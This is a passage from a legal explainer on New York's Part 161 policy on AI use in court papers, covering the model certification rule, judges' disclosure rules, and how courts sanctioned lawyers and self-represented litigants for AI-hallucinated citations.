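Under section 161.4, a judge "may, in its discretion," adopt a part rule on the subject. Zayas encouraged judges who want one to use the model rule in Appendix A.

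The model rule begins by warning that anyone who uses an AI tool should understand what it can and cannot do, and should know that it may invent facts and citations. It then describes what a signature already certifies, and requires the filer to review the paper carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases, statutes or "other material". By signing, the filer certifies that the review took place and that the paper contains no invented material. A filer who does not comply may face a sanction or other remedy.

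The model rule also covers papers that one party serves on another, but only documents prepared for submission to a court count as papers. A letter demanding payment, for example, would not count merely because a lawyer sent it to the other side during a case.

### What changed after October 2025

Zayas kept the structure of the proposal that the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts had sent to the Administrative Board but changed the wording in several places.

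| Subject | Proposal, October 2025 | Order, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Generative AI | AI in general |
| Definition of AI | Includes systems that "generate content" | Longer, but does not mention generating content |
| Cases covered | All state courts, with no mention of case types | All state courts, civil and criminal cases |
| Basis for what a signature certifies | "Existing rules", citing Part 130 | "Existing authority", citing Part 130 as an example |

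The New York State Office of Court Administration posted the public comments on the proposal alongside the record of its adoption. In his order, Zayas did not explain the changes or attribute any of them to a comment.

Dropping the word "generative" widened the policy. Under the October draft, a judge could have required lawyers to disclose using other kinds of AI, such as software that ranks search results, without going against the policy. The final version discourages such requirements too. Judges deciding whether their own rules fit the policy also don't have to determine whether a particular feature of a word processor is generative.

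The new definition no longer mentions producing text, which makes it an odd fit for the problem of invented cases. It follows a federal statute that the committee had quoted in part. A chatbot still seems to qualify because it works by predicting words, but only readers who know that will see why. A grammar checker built on machine learning probably qualifies too, while a spell checker that only compares words with a list probably doesn't, because it builds no model.

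Paykin contrasts Part 161 with Assembly Bill 8546, whose definition of generative AI he considers far too broad. He argues that Part 161 avoids this problem by tying the filer's obligation to the contents of the paper. He describes the obligation fairly, but Part 161's definition is also broad and could cover the translation and grammar tools he lists. A lawyer who used one of those tools would have to swear a separate affidavit under the bill, but would only have to check the paper under the model rule.

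Gerald Lebovits, a trial judge in Manhattan, pointed out another gap in his August 2026 article for NYSBA. Part 161 defines AI but not "AI tool", so it is unclear whether the term covers AI search functions in legal databases or the automatic summaries in search engines. He thinks this matters because the technology changes faster than the terms used in rules. Overall, he still considers the rule's breadth a strength, since it leaves room for responsible use where many other policies are restrictive. Even he described the policy as one on generative AI, and he restored the word "generative" in brackets when quoting section 161.3.

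The change from "existing rules" to "existing authority" probably follows from the mention of criminal cases, although this is an inference. The draft model rule stated that, under existing rules, a signature certifies that a paper contains no false factual statement or frivolous argument. It cited only two sections of Part 130 for this, so a criminal court judge who adopted that text would have been relying on rules that don't apply there. "Authority" can include court decisions and a judge's inherent powers, and Zayas added "e.g." before the reference to Part 130. But he named no other source for the certification, so the statement about signatures remains doubtful in a criminal case, especially for a defendant without a lawyer.

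### Whether the model rule only restates the old duty

In its memorandum, the committee said there was no need for "a novel rule imposing a new duty". Anna Mercado Clark, a partner at the law firm Phillips Lytle, similarly called the rule another reminder of an ethical obligation lawyers already have, and said it was much less restrictive than local rules elsewhere in the country, according to the firm's *New York Judges Get Fresh Guidance on AI-Generated Errors in Court Papers* (2026). In the article's subtitle, however, Henry described the proposal as expanding the duty to check for AI errors.

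The text supports Henry. Under Part 130, signers certify only what they know or believe after a reasonable inquiry, while under the model rule they certify outright that the paper contains nothing fabricated. Suppose a lawyer compares 40 citations with the original decisions but overlooks one sentence that a chatbot inserted into a long quotation. The lawyer can argue under Part 130 that the inquiry was reasonable, but under the model rule the certification is false, however careful the lawyer was.

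A judge could still read the model rule and Part 130 together. The sentence setting out the filer's duty begins with "Accordingly" and comes right after the reference to Part 130, which suggests that the committee meant to apply the older standard rather than replace it. Sanctions are also optional. The model rule names no amount and no separate power to impose them, so a judge in a civil case would presumably turn to Part 130, where the reasonableness of the inquiry matters again. The committee could easily have avoided the question by writing "after a reasonable inquiry" into the model rule.

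The model rule is also narrower than Part 130 in that it applies only to a person "who uses" an AI tool. A lawyer who copies an invented case from a colleague's memo, without using AI, gives no special certification. To enforce the model rule strictly, a judge would have to find out whether the filer used AI, a question the committee had called irrelevant. This is less of an obstacle because the definition of AI is so broad that almost everyone who writes on a modern computer uses something that could count.

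In criminal cases, the model rule may do more than restate existing law. Neither Part 130 nor the ethics code covers self-represented defendants there, so a judge who adopts the rule gives them an express duty to check AI-assisted papers, perhaps for the first time. It is less clear whether a part rule alone would allow the judge to fine them.

### Whether a judge can still require disclosure or ban AI

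The policy is weakly worded. Section 161.1 provides that it "shall apply" to all courts, but the policy itself states only what "should not" happen. Part 161 does not cancel judges' existing part rules or set a deadline for revising them. Florida's administrative order, by contrast, expressly overrode local disclosure and certification requirements.

The committee seems to have intended this. It wanted to set "some outer limits" on judges' rules, but its annual report described the aim as discouraging rules that are too restrictive. The memorandum describes the policy as a way to "assist judges by articulating broad precepts", and the committee repeatedly stressed judicial independence. The court system's June notice, published by NYSBA, states even more plainly that judges may write their own AI rules, use the model rule or add nothing.

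On the other hand, "shall apply" seems to accomplish little if judges may ignore section 161.3 whenever they like. A lawyer fined only for failing to disclose AI use in an error-free paper could argue on appeal that the judge penalized conduct the court system's own policy allows, and that section 161.4 gives judges discretion over how to regulate AI only within the limits set by section 161.3. No appellate court appears to have decided the question.

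For now, the better reading is that a judge can still require disclosure, although this goes against the policy. The same is true of a ban on AI, because the policy uses the words "should not" for both. Lebovits cites a June 2026 presentation in which Michael Chu recommended that New York courts use the model rule and not create part rules that ban AI or require disclosure at filing. Chu would hardly have needed to recommend this if Part 161 already made such rules invalid.

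The policy protects AI use only if the filer meets the usual duties, so a judge could stay within it while forbidding AI to a litigant who had repeatedly submitted invented cases. Section 161.3 also does not mention special certifications. Requiring every filer to certify that all cited authorities exist, whether or not they used AI, would therefore be entirely within the policy. A rule that requires only AI users to certify is different, because the certificate reveals that they used AI.

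### The part rules that remain

Aaron Maslow, a trial judge in Brooklyn, has one of the strictest AI rules the committee cited. His rules on the New York State Unified Court System's *Hon. Aaron D. Maslow* page are marked as updated on April 20, 2026, almost four weeks after Zayas signed the order. They still require a certification with every motion submission, even from people who did not use AI. The filer must state either that no generative AI program drafted any affidavit, affirmation or memorandum, or that a lawyer or self-represented party reviewed and approved all the generated text. Filers who used a program must name it and identify the parts of each document it drafted. A lawyer who discovers hallucinations in the other side's papers must tell Maslow immediately.

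In a decision published by FindLaw, the court found that the defendants had disclosed their AI use but had not complied with Maslow's rule. Their proposed amended answer included a certification that they had used generative AI "solely for drafting assistance" and that the signer had reviewed and approved the document. The certification referred only to "the document", so it did not cover the other papers they had submitted. It also didn't name the program. The decision quotes the rule as it stood in October 2025, before Part 161, but the current rule would produce the same result.

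Lebovits looked at several New York City judges' part rules in late July 2026, almost two months after Part 161 took effect. He found these requirements:

| Judge | County | Disclose AI use | Name the tool | Identify AI-written parts | Certify or affirm a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron Maslow | Kings (Brooklyn) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sharon Bourne-Clarke | Kings (Brooklyn) | Yes | – | – | Yes |
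| Kathy King | New York (Manhattan) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kathleen Waterman-Marshall | New York (Manhattan) | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Mojgan Lancman | Queens | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Catherine DiDomenico | Richmond (Staten Island) | Not expressly | – | – | Yes |

A dash means Lebovits does not mention such a requirement. At least five judges were still requiring what the policy discourages. He gives no figure for how many judges have adopted the model rule, so we can't tell from the list whether these judges are unusual. Lebovits has added no AI rule to his own part rules, because he thinks Part 161, Part 130 and the ethics code make one unnecessary. He warns that a certification that satisfies DiDomenico might not satisfy Maslow.

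The committee also cited rules by Justices Grace Hanlon in Chautauqua County, Jeffrey Pearlman in Manhattan and David Zuckerman in Westchester County, and the protocols of the Suffolk County Surrogate's Court. Greenberg Traurig reported in November 2025 that Hanlon required filers to disclose when generative AI drafted any filing and to state that they had verified every citation. Lebovits's list does not include these three judges or the Suffolk court, so it is unclear whether they have revised their rules since June.

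### The Commercial Division's own proposals

Judges in the Commercial Division, which hears business disputes, had also written AI rules before Part 161. *AI in New York Litigation* (Pavlus, Berman and Downs, January 2026) describes the rules of two of them, Nancy Bannon and Peter Weinmann. Bannon required filers to certify with any motion, hearing or trial submission either that they had used no AI or that a lawyer had reviewed and approved everything it produced. Those who had used AI also had to identify the tool and the passages it drafted. Weinmann required similar details, along with a certification that a human had checked the AI's work for accuracy and applicability.

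In June 2025, the division's advisory council had proposed a common rule, Rule 6(e). It would have recognized that a lawyer or self-represented party might reasonably decide to use generative AI for briefs, letters and memoranda. Anyone filing such material would have certified "the accuracy and reliability of such material and any statements made therein." The council presented this as applying existing duties and thought businesses would object to unnecessary disclosure or certification requirements.

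Taken literally, that certification was more demanding than the one in the model rule. A filer would have vouched that every statement was accurate, not just that nothing was fabricated, with no allowance for a reasonable mistake. Rule 6(e) would also have applied throughout the division, while judges can decline to adopt the model rule. But unlike the model rule, Rule 6(e) did not warn people that AI tools invent cases.

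Pavlus and colleagues thought Rule 6(e) might make individual judges' procedures unnecessary, although some judges might still add requirements. The committee advised against Rule 6(e), and Part 161 now covers the Commercial Division along with every other state court. Lawyers there have the same reason as lawyers elsewhere to read the judge's part rules first.

On April 15, 2026, three weeks after Zayas signed the order, the New York State Office of Court Administration invited comments on another amendment to Commercial Division Rule 6, "regarding citations". The amendment's one-line description does not mention AI, although the description of the 2025 proposal did. Rule 6 deals with the form of papers, so the amendment may concern only how lawyers present citations. The comment period ended on May 22, and the Office has not listed the amendment as adopted.

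### Four examples

Suppose a lawyer has a chatbot draft a brief, checks it and files it. The policy clearly applies, because the brief is a paper and the chatbot is AI. The judge should neither forbid this use nor require the lawyer to disclose it at filing. The lawyer's actual duties still depend on the judge. If the judge has no AI rule, the lawyer signs as usual under Part 130. If the judge has adopted the model rule, the signature also certifies that the brief contains nothing fabricated. A lawyer appearing before Maslow must name the chatbot and identify the parts it drafted.

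A witness's affidavit that a lawyer has polished with a word processor's AI is harder to classify, because it can be both a paper and evidence. If it counts as evidence, the policy doesn't stop a judge from asking about the AI. If it counts as a paper, the model rule attaches the certification to the signature of "an attorney or party", but the only person who signs the affidavit may be a witness who is neither.

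Polishing can also change what a witness says. A program that edits for confidence might turn "I think the light was red" into "The light was red." The new sentence is no longer the witness's account, even though it cites no fictitious authority. Many routine suggestions are harmless. A 2024 ethics opinion of the New York City Bar Association, quoted by Paykin, notes that Microsoft Word uses generative AI for grammar checks and autocomplete, and adds that it is not suggesting lawyers must disclose this.

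If a lawyer uses AI to sharpen a dark photograph of an accident and offers it as evidence, Part 161 doesn't apply to the photograph. The judge can require the lawyer to disclose the enhancement, or refuse to admit the picture, without departing from the policy. The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts noted in its memorandum that courts might prohibit some uses of AI on evidence. The lawyer's brief about the photograph is still a paper, so if a chatbot drafting it describes a car that isn't in the picture, the model rule covers that invented detail.

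Finally, suppose a lawyer cites a real case for something it does not hold. The brief is a paper, but the model rule's review duty does not apply if the lawyer used no AI. If a chatbot supplied the citation, whether the material counts as fabricated or fictitious depends on the kind of mistake. An invented quotation is fabricated "other material" even though the case exists, and a wholly invented holding probably is too. But if the chatbot misread a difficult passage, or mistook the losing side's argument for the court's, applying either label is a stretch. The judge would then have to ask whether the argument was frivolous under Part 130, as if the model rule did not exist.

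## How New York courts respond to false citations

New York judges who find a false citation still rely on Part 130, as they did before Part 161 took effect on June 1, 2026. No decision since then appears to have relied on the new rule. One reason is that Part 161 gives filers no instructions unless their judge has adopted the model rule. Another is that courts are often still dealing with papers filed months earlier. A Brooklyn judge decided *Kleyman Law Group v. Kaloidis* on April 13, seven weeks before the rule took effect, although *What New York actually decided about AI in legal practice*, an article in the newsletter Bad Faith, presents the decision as an example of the state's approach in operation.

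### Who notices a false citation

In the two main decisions of January 2026, *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier* and *Cassata v. Macrina*, the opposing lawyers found the false citations. Opposing lawyers have the strongest reason to look up a case cited against their client.

However, opponents may miss false citations or say nothing about them. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, a woman who tripped on a loose sidewalk brick appealed after losing her lawsuit against the city and the owner of the neighboring property. Her lawyer's brief relied on three nonexistent cases, and neither opponent told the court. The Second Department's judges raised the problem themselves at oral argument on May 20, 2026. In *Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys' Faulty Reliance*, Flanagan (2026) reports that the judges criticized the opposing lawyers for their silence in the June 23 decision, and he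 concludes that the court expects lawyers to report hallucinations in their opponents' briefs.

That expectation goes beyond the usual ethical duty. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* explains that lawyers must report other lawyers' substantial misconduct if they know of it, but need not investigate every filing. It describes a trend in recent rulings toward requiring every party to check every other party's citations. This would catch more errors, but the innocent side would have to do the checking that the filer skipped, and would recover the cost only if the court ordered the filer to pay its legal fees.

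False citations sometimes go unnoticed until after a court has ruled. While considering sanctions in *LeTennier*, the Third Department reviewed the papers already filed and found nonexistent cases in a motion by the borrower that had been granted in part.

### The order to explain and the hearing

Part 130 requires a hearing for the filer, so a judge usually starts with an order to show cause, which directs the filer to explain why the court should not penalize them. The Second Department issued one on its own initiative on March 27 in *Washington Avenue Owner LLC v Sentinel Real Estate Corporation* (2026). The order gave the parties a month to file sworn statements about a brief "containing fabricated and/or erroneous legal authority". The court did not mention AI in the order, and did not have to, because Part 130 applies to a false citation from any source.

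A court can also get the explanation in other ways. In *Landberg*, the judges asked about the citations at oral argument and then had the lawyers on all sides write to them about sanctions. In *LeTennier*, the bank had already asked for sanctions, and the court decided that request together with the appeal.

*Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.* (2026), from the Supreme Court in Suffolk County, gives the fullest account of a hearing. The owners of a house on Dune Road in Westhampton Dunes sued their architect after its wooden frame collapsed in 2023. On November 17, 2025, a junior lawyer for the architect filed papers that cited two nonexistent cases, one of them with an invented quotation. She also cited two real cases for points they do not support. The owners' lawyers said she had copied nearly all of the brief from one in an unrelated case. The judge in that case had already criticized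 the earlier brief for citing nonexistent authorities.

The junior lawyer sent the court a letter apologizing for "citation inaccuracies" and asking permission to replace the papers. Her supervisor and another senior member of the firm had revised the letter, which did not state where the text came from or that any case was invented. Justice Linda Kevins issued an order to show cause on December 9 and held the hearing on December 22.

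At the hearing, the junior lawyer apologized but denied using AI. She said she had found the other brief on Westlaw and pasted from it without checking. Kevins doubted her account but held that citing nonexistent cases is sanctionable whether or not a lawyer used AI. Part 161's model rule covers only AI users, so it would not have applied to her if she was telling the truth.

Her supervisor told Kevins that he did not "really know how to use any AI stuff", although he thought the firm had recently acquired Westlaw's AI version. Kevins reasoned that the supervisor could not properly oversee an associate's use of a tool he did not understand. The firm's handbook had rules on AI, but they did not address copying from someone else's brief, and the supervisor conceded this might be a gap.

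Kevins struck the papers and refused to let the architect's lawyers replace them. She fined the two lawyers $1,000 each and ordered their firm to pay $8,000 toward the owners' legal costs. She found that the lawyers and the firm had violated several ethics rules, including the duty of candor, but did not refer them for discipline. She recommended courses on AI but did not require them.

### Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier

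The Third Department, which hears appeals from the Albany region and other parts of upstate New York, decided *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier* (2026) on January 8, 2026, the day the court system published the committee's report. The court described its ruling as the first New York appellate decision on sanctions for misusing generative AI.

Jean LeTennier had stopped paying a mortgage on a property in Delaware County. The bank sued to foreclose in 2018 and won, and the Third Department upheld the result in 2020. LeTennier then filed at least seven motions challenging it, mostly without a lawyer and mainly arguing that the bank had no right to sue. The trial judge struck more than 20 of his documents and barred him from filing further motions unless the judge first signed an order. LeTennier appealed again, this time with a lawyer.

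The lawyer's opening brief cited six cases that do not exist. The bank pointed this out, suggested AI as the cause and asked for sanctions. He called the citations citation or formatting errors and said he would correct them in his reply brief, but he then cited more fake cases in opposing the request for sanctions. His reply brief admitted that citing fictitious cases was "a serious error" but corrected nothing. He later sent the court two letters about a bankruptcy stay that cited more fake cases. Including those in the earlier motion, the court counted at least 23 fabricated cases in five filings, more than half of them submitted after he knew of the problem.

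One of the invented cases was "Tishman Realty & Construction Co. v Regan", which supposedly clarified the provision at issue in the appeal. Its citation belongs to an Illinois case with a different name. He also cited a real decision, *Wells Fargo Bank v Erobobo*, for the opposite of what it held.

In NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026), the appellate lawyer Cynthia Feathers recounts that a judge at oral argument asked the lawyer who had filed the papers about "the elephant in the room". He replied that the citations were not important to the main issues, and the court answered, "They are important to us." He reluctantly conceded that he had used AI but maintained that he had checked his papers, and estimated that 90% of his citations were accurate. The judges wrote that even if this estimate were true, it would be "simply unacceptable by any measure of candor to any court".

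In *LeTennier*, the court held that citing fabricated authority is always "completely without merit in law", the first kind of frivolous conduct under Part 130. It reasoned that an invented case is not existing law, so it can't support a reasonable argument for applying or changing existing law. It added that a fake citation may be sanctionable even when the legal point is correct, because the other side and the judges still have to spend time exposing it. This holding largely answers the objection that Part 130 penalizes false statements of fact but not of law, because a judge does not have to decide which of the two a fake citation is.

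The judges thought AI could save clients money and improve access to justice, particularly in rural areas. They compared its output to the work of a paralegal or an intern, which a lawyer must also check.

The penalties came to $10,000, but only half of that was for the misuse of AI:

| Who paid | For misusing AI | For the frivolous appeal |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| LeTennier | – | $2,500 |

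Other accounts do not make this division clear. Bad Faith reports a $7,500 sanction for a brief with six fictitious cases. That amount combines the lawyer's two penalties, and the six cases are only those in the opening brief. In a chart attached to her decision in *Cassata*, Kevins lists $7,500 for the lawyer and $2,500 for the client beside the fabricated cases, but does not mention that half the total was for bringing a baseless appeal.

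LeTennier may have had more to do with the fake cases than his penalty reflects. The court noted that many of the documents came from a program registered in his name, and that his lawyer seemed unfamiliar with some of the papers he had supposedly filed. Even if LeTennier wrote them, the lawyer was responsible because he had signed them.

### What determines the penalty

The Third Department said the amount of the sanction depends on how many cases or legal propositions the filer made up and whether there were also fake quotations. Courts also consider whether the filer continued after a warning, admitted the error and showed remorse, and how much the fakes affected the case. Kevins borrowed a shorter test from a federal decision in Oklahoma. Under that test, courts consider whether the lawyer checked every authority and promptly admitted and corrected the errors, and whether the firm supervised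 the lawyer properly.

In *Idehen v Stoute-Phillip*, a 2025 trial court decision from Queens, a landlord's lawyer said he had used Microsoft Copilot, then blamed malware, then returned to the Copilot explanation. In *Grymes Development Company v Fodera*, a trial court decision from Staten Island the same year, a lawyer used AI for a motion and cited one nonexistent case with invented quotations, but he promptly admitted it and apologized.

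| Decision | False authorities | Financial penalties | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Idehen*, July 2025 | 7 nonexistent or erroneous cases | Lawyer: $1,000 | Referral for discipline |
| *Grymes*, November 2025 | 1 nonexistent case, invented quotations | Fine of $2,000; $16,993.50 in legal fees | Motion denied for good |
| *LeTennier*, January 2026 | At least 23 nonexistent cases, others misdescribed | Lawyer: $5,000, not counting the penalties for the appeal | – |
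| *Cassata*, January 2026 | 2 nonexistent cases, 1 invented quotation, 2 misused cases | Two lawyers: $1,000 each; firm: $8,000 in legal fees | Papers struck |
| *Julien*, May 2026 | 1 nonexistent case | Self-represented father: $250 | – |
| *Landberg*, June 2026 | 3 nonexistent cases, invented quotations, others misdescribed | Lawyer: $8,000; firm: $2,500 | Discipline left to the grievance committee |

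The number of fake cases is a poor guide to the total cost. *Grymes* involved one fake case and a lawyer who admitted it, yet the fine and fees came to almost $19,000, the most in the table. Nearly all of that was legal fees, which depend mainly on how much work the other side did and whether it asks to be repaid, and an apology doesn't reduce the hours already spent. In *Landberg*, neither opponent asked for costs or submitted bills, so the court awarded none, according to Loudon's *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* (2026).

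An opponent who doesn't report false citations may lose the chance to recover fees. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal included in Kevins's chart, a lawyer had to pay $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations. The other side got no fees, partly because it had not alerted the court. Paying the fees of opponents who report false citations seems a better way to encourage checking than criticizing those who stay silent.

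Candor affects the fine more than the fees. The lawyer in *Landberg* declined a 15-minute recess to prepare an explanation. Flanagan reports that he told the judges the cases had come from one of the two big legal databases, a book, or someone else's case or brief. He later admitted that AI had hallucinated them and that he should have said so, but he could not remember which tool he had used. One of his invented quotations attributed to the state's highest court the opposite of what it had said. His $8,000 fine exceeded the fine for AI misuse in *LeTennier*, although he had cited far fewer fake cases.

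Courts may also be losing patience. In *Landberg*, the judges observed that the media had been reporting on AI's unreliability in legal work "for years". The comparison with *LeTennier* is only limited evidence of this, though, because different judges decided the two cases five months apart.

A court can fine a firm even if the firm has a policy on AI. In *Landberg*, the court fined the firm although its lawyer had broken a policy requiring him to check AI research personally, and the firm described his record there as unblemished. Inexperience didn't protect the junior lawyer in *Cassata* either, who had been a member of the bar for little more than a year when she filed the papers.

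Federal courts have gone much further. In an Oregon case that Feathers describes, the plaintiffs' lawyers had to pay $95,000 in legal fees, and one of them another $15,500. In *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue*, a federal judge in Manhattan entered judgment against a defendant whose lawyer kept filing false citations. Such a penalty hurts the client most, even if the client did not know what the lawyer was doing.

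### Professional discipline

In February 2026 the First Department publicly censured Omid Zareh, a New York lawyer, over a brief drafted with AI. *Matter of Zareh* (2026) began in a federal court in Texas, where he was one of the lawyers responsible for the brief, which repeatedly misrepresented case law. The lawyers blamed "siloed research" and poor coordination. The judge found that ChatGPT misdescribed at least one of the cases in the same way as the brief. The associate who drafted the brief denied using AI, but the judge did not believe him and reprimanded the lawyers.

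New York then used reciprocal discipline, which allows it to penalize its lawyers for misconduct that another jurisdiction has already punished. Zareh objected that the Texas judge had applied a rule of civil procedure, not an ethics rule. The First Department answered that the same conduct would violate New York's ban on frivolous litigation, and that Zareh had failed to supervise the associate properly.

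Zareh probably did not know at first that AI had written the brief, but the Texas judge called it bad faith "to file this brief and then to come back and defend it". The First Department treated this as evidence of actual knowledge. A lawyer who carelessly files a false citation can therefore commit knowing misconduct by defending it without checking.

The First Department had used the same procedure in 2025 in *Matter of Matos*, when it censured a lawyer whom the US Patent and Trademark Office had already reprimanded over false citations. Neither case shows what New York's own grievance committees do when they investigate a false citation in state court. *Ader* and *Idehen* both led to referrals, but the outcomes may never become public if the committees issue private letters.

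### People without lawyers

Self-represented litigants are subject to Part 161 and, in most civil cases, Part 130, but not to the lawyers' ethics code, so they may be fined but cannot be censured.

New York judges have usually been lenient about false citations. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counted at least 13 cases in the year to February 2026 in which New York judges responded to false material with sanctions or warnings. Six involved self-represented litigants, none of whom received a large fine. Not everyone in these cases admitted using AI.

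Kevins's chart includes two New York cases from 2025 involving false citations. In *NewRez v Morton*, a self-represented litigant cited four nonexistent or erroneous cases to the First Department, which imposed no sanction. In *Augustin v Formula 3 Brooklyn*, the judge had already warned the litigant about AI but, after considering all the papers, denied the motion without imposing a sanction.

*Matter of Julien v Arthur* (2026) was the first New York appellate decision to fine a self-represented litigant for a false citation. Kevin Julien was in a dispute with his child's mother over custody and visits. He accused the family court judge of bias and cited only a nonexistent case as support. According to the opinion, as quoted in New York Appellate Digest, his conduct met two definitions of frivolousness because it was without legal merit and involved false statements of fact.

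The court stressed that Julien had cited only a "limited number" of cases, so checking them would not have taken long. This gives some idea of what a reasonable inquiry means for someone without a legal database, although the standard could differ for a longer brief. Julien acknowledged responsibility and had made the mistake only once, which Flanagan thinks helped keep the fine to $250. In *Landberg*, the same court distinguished Julien's case from that of "a trained attorney with access to legal research materials".

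Losing the right to have a case heard can be a far greater loss than the fines that lawyers have paid. *AI v. Nicki Minaj*, a news story about AI in New York's courts, reports that a judge threw out an entire lawsuit by a group of organizers without a lawyer after learning about problems with their brief. One of them, Louis Flores, said they had worked for six years to get a judge to look at the case. "We're getting blamed for being poor and not having attorneys," he said.

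In *Torres v Spraker*, decided on May 20, 2026, Justice Rebecca Slezak in Montgomery County addressed the use of AI in papers that had no false case citations, because they cited only statutes. The self-represented plaintiffs admitted using AI to draft them. Slezak considered their use of AI, in place of proper research or a lawyer, a "fundamental issue" that she had to address. She wrote that AI is not legal authority and that its research is limited to the data in the application and the user's prompts. That limit no longer applies to tools that search the web or a legal database. Her concern about AI itself also fits poorly with the court system's policy, which took effect twelve days after her decision.

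Courts in other states have differed widely in how they respond to self-represented litigants who file false citations. In *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone, LLC* (2024), the Colorado Court of Appeals declined to sanction a man who had filed hallucinated citations, but warned lawyers and self-represented parties that it might sanction them in future. Earlier that year, in *Kruse v. Karlen*, a Missouri appeals court had ordered a self-represented man to pay $10,000. The opinion in *LeTennier* cites the Missouri case as an attorney's, apparently by mistake, and gives the number of fabricated citations as 22. In May 2026, Mealey's *Pro Se AI Briefing Errors Met With Varying Outcomes* (2026) reported on three recent decisions by state appellate courts, in which one court ordered a dismissal, another imposed thousands of dollars in legal fees, and the third gave only a warning.

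For people representing themselves, New York's committee preferred guidance to restrictions, which its subcommittee on access to the courts thought might be unworkable and might keep people from useful help. The committee issued its guide for lawyers on October 26, 2026, according to a Taiwanese news service, but the companion guide for people without lawyers does not appear to have been published yet. Judges can therefore fine these litigants for failing to check their citations, even though the court system has not yet given them the promised explanation of how to do it.

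Lenient treatment still burdens the other side, which has to check a self-represented litigant's citations too. According to NYSBA's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era*, a Brooklyn judge made this point about a self-represented defendant's AI-generated motions and said that the rules on AI apply to lawyers and self-represented litigants alike. A sensible compromise is to disregard the false citation, explain the problem and save fines for repeat offenders. Julien's $250 fine was slightly stricter than that.

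### Whether penalties deter

The Third Department meant its $5,000 sanction in *LeTennier* to deter other lawyers as well as punish the lawyer in that case. So far it is hard to tell whether such penalties are working.

The most discouraging evidence comes from *LeTennier* and *Ader*, where lawyers who had been caught answered requests for sanctions with more false citations. But judges write long opinions about such lawyers because they behaved so badly. A lawyer who is caught once, apologizes and checks every citation from then on may never appear in a published decision again.

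New cases also keep appearing. The lawyer in *Cassata* filed her papers less than seven weeks after *Ader* and one week after *Grymes*, so if she had heard of those decisions, they did not deter her. The cases after *LeTennier*, which was decided in January 2026, are weaker evidence about deterrence. *Landberg* was an appeal from a December 2024 ruling and *Washington Avenue* from a March 2025 ruling, so the lawyers may well have filed the false citations before *LeTennier* could have influenced them.

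Even a reliable count of new cases would not show whether penalties work, because nobody knows how many papers people prepare with AI. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 AI-assisted briefs one year and 20 contain a false citation. The next year they file 4,000, and 40 contain one. The number of bad briefs has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 2% to 1%. Penalties might have made lawyers more careful, or the software might have improved. A falling count would be just as ambiguous, and Charlotin credits the recent decline in his worldwide figures mostly to better AI.

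Fines alone may do little to deter false citations. Someone who believes a chatbot's citations are real doesn't expect a fine. For a lawyer who does know the risk, the chance of being caught matters as much as the amount. If courts catch one bad brief in ten and fine the lawyer $5,000, the average fine per bad brief is $500. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour could save more than that by skipping two hours of checking. Public embarrassment and the threat of discipline may worry lawyers more than the money.

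Penalties on firms are more promising. A firm can require its lawyers to check citations and can discipline those who don't, and it has future cases and clients to protect. The firm in *Cassata* gave all its lawyers more training on its AI policy, and its supervisor promised to address copying from other briefs as well. The firm in *Landberg* told the court it would immediately discipline anyone who broke its rules in future. Both firms made these changes or promises while facing sanctions, so it is not yet clear whether they will keep checking citations once their cases are over.

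## How lawyers are told to check AI-assisted papers

The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts expected education and the duty that comes with signing a paper to prevent false citations better than bans or disclosure rules would. Part 161 itself contains little instruction. The model rule, which Pospis Law's *New York Courts’ New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) quotes, requires AI users to review a paper carefully and make sure nothing in it is invented, but it doesn't explain how. The committee published its explanation for lawyers on October 26, 2026, almost five months after the rule took effect. The state bar association approved much longer guidelines five days later.

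Judges and court staff must complete training before they use generative AI, but Part 161 requires no formal training of lawyers, as Lebovits points out in his New York State Bar Association (NYSBA) article. He lists three required courses for judges and staff, including one called "AI and Sensitive Info Don't Mix". Lawyers can choose from articles, such as Fox's *How To Avoid an AI Horror Story: Verify, Verify, Verify* (2026), and paid courses. In February 2026, the NYSBA offered a one-hour webinar on the ethics of generative AI, which cost nonmembers $395.

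According to Lebovits, Columbia Law School planned to have first-year students edit AI-drafted work starting in fall 2026. In July, Connecticut's Supreme Court ordered a lawyer to take extra courses on ethics and AI after he filed seven hallucinated citations in two cases. Voluntary education probably works best for lawyers who already worry about the problem, because those who have never heard of hallucinations have little reason to look for a guide to them.

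### The committee's guide for lawyers

何 gives the fullest account of the October guide, with a Chinese version of its title that translates roughly as "The Risks of Using AI to Prepare Court Documents: What Every Lawyer Should Know". The committee wants lawyers to understand how the technology works and to verify independently every fact, quotation and claim from an AI tool. It recommends checking the output in an established legal database such as Westlaw or LexisNexis. It also advises lawyers to look for hidden bias and inappropriate wording, and to keep a written record of how they verified the text.

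This advice covers more than citations. If a chatbot drafting a brief writes that a tenant complained on March 3, no legal database will confirm the date. The lawyer has to find it in the tenant's email or affidavit.

The committee can only advise, and Lebovits notes that it has no authority to issue ethical standards. The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026) says that under the committee's guide lawyers "must verify every citation and document it," but "must" is too strong if it suggests that the guide is a rule. A lawyer who checks every citation but keeps no record has ignored the committee's advice without breaking Part 130 or Part 161.

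The guide could still matter in a sanctions dispute. In civil cases, judges' power to fine lawyers for false papers comes from Part 130, not the Rules of Professional Conduct. Part 130 requires a reasonable inquiry, and a judge deciding what was reasonable might ask why a lawyer skipped a check the court system had publicly recommended.

### The State Bar's guidelines

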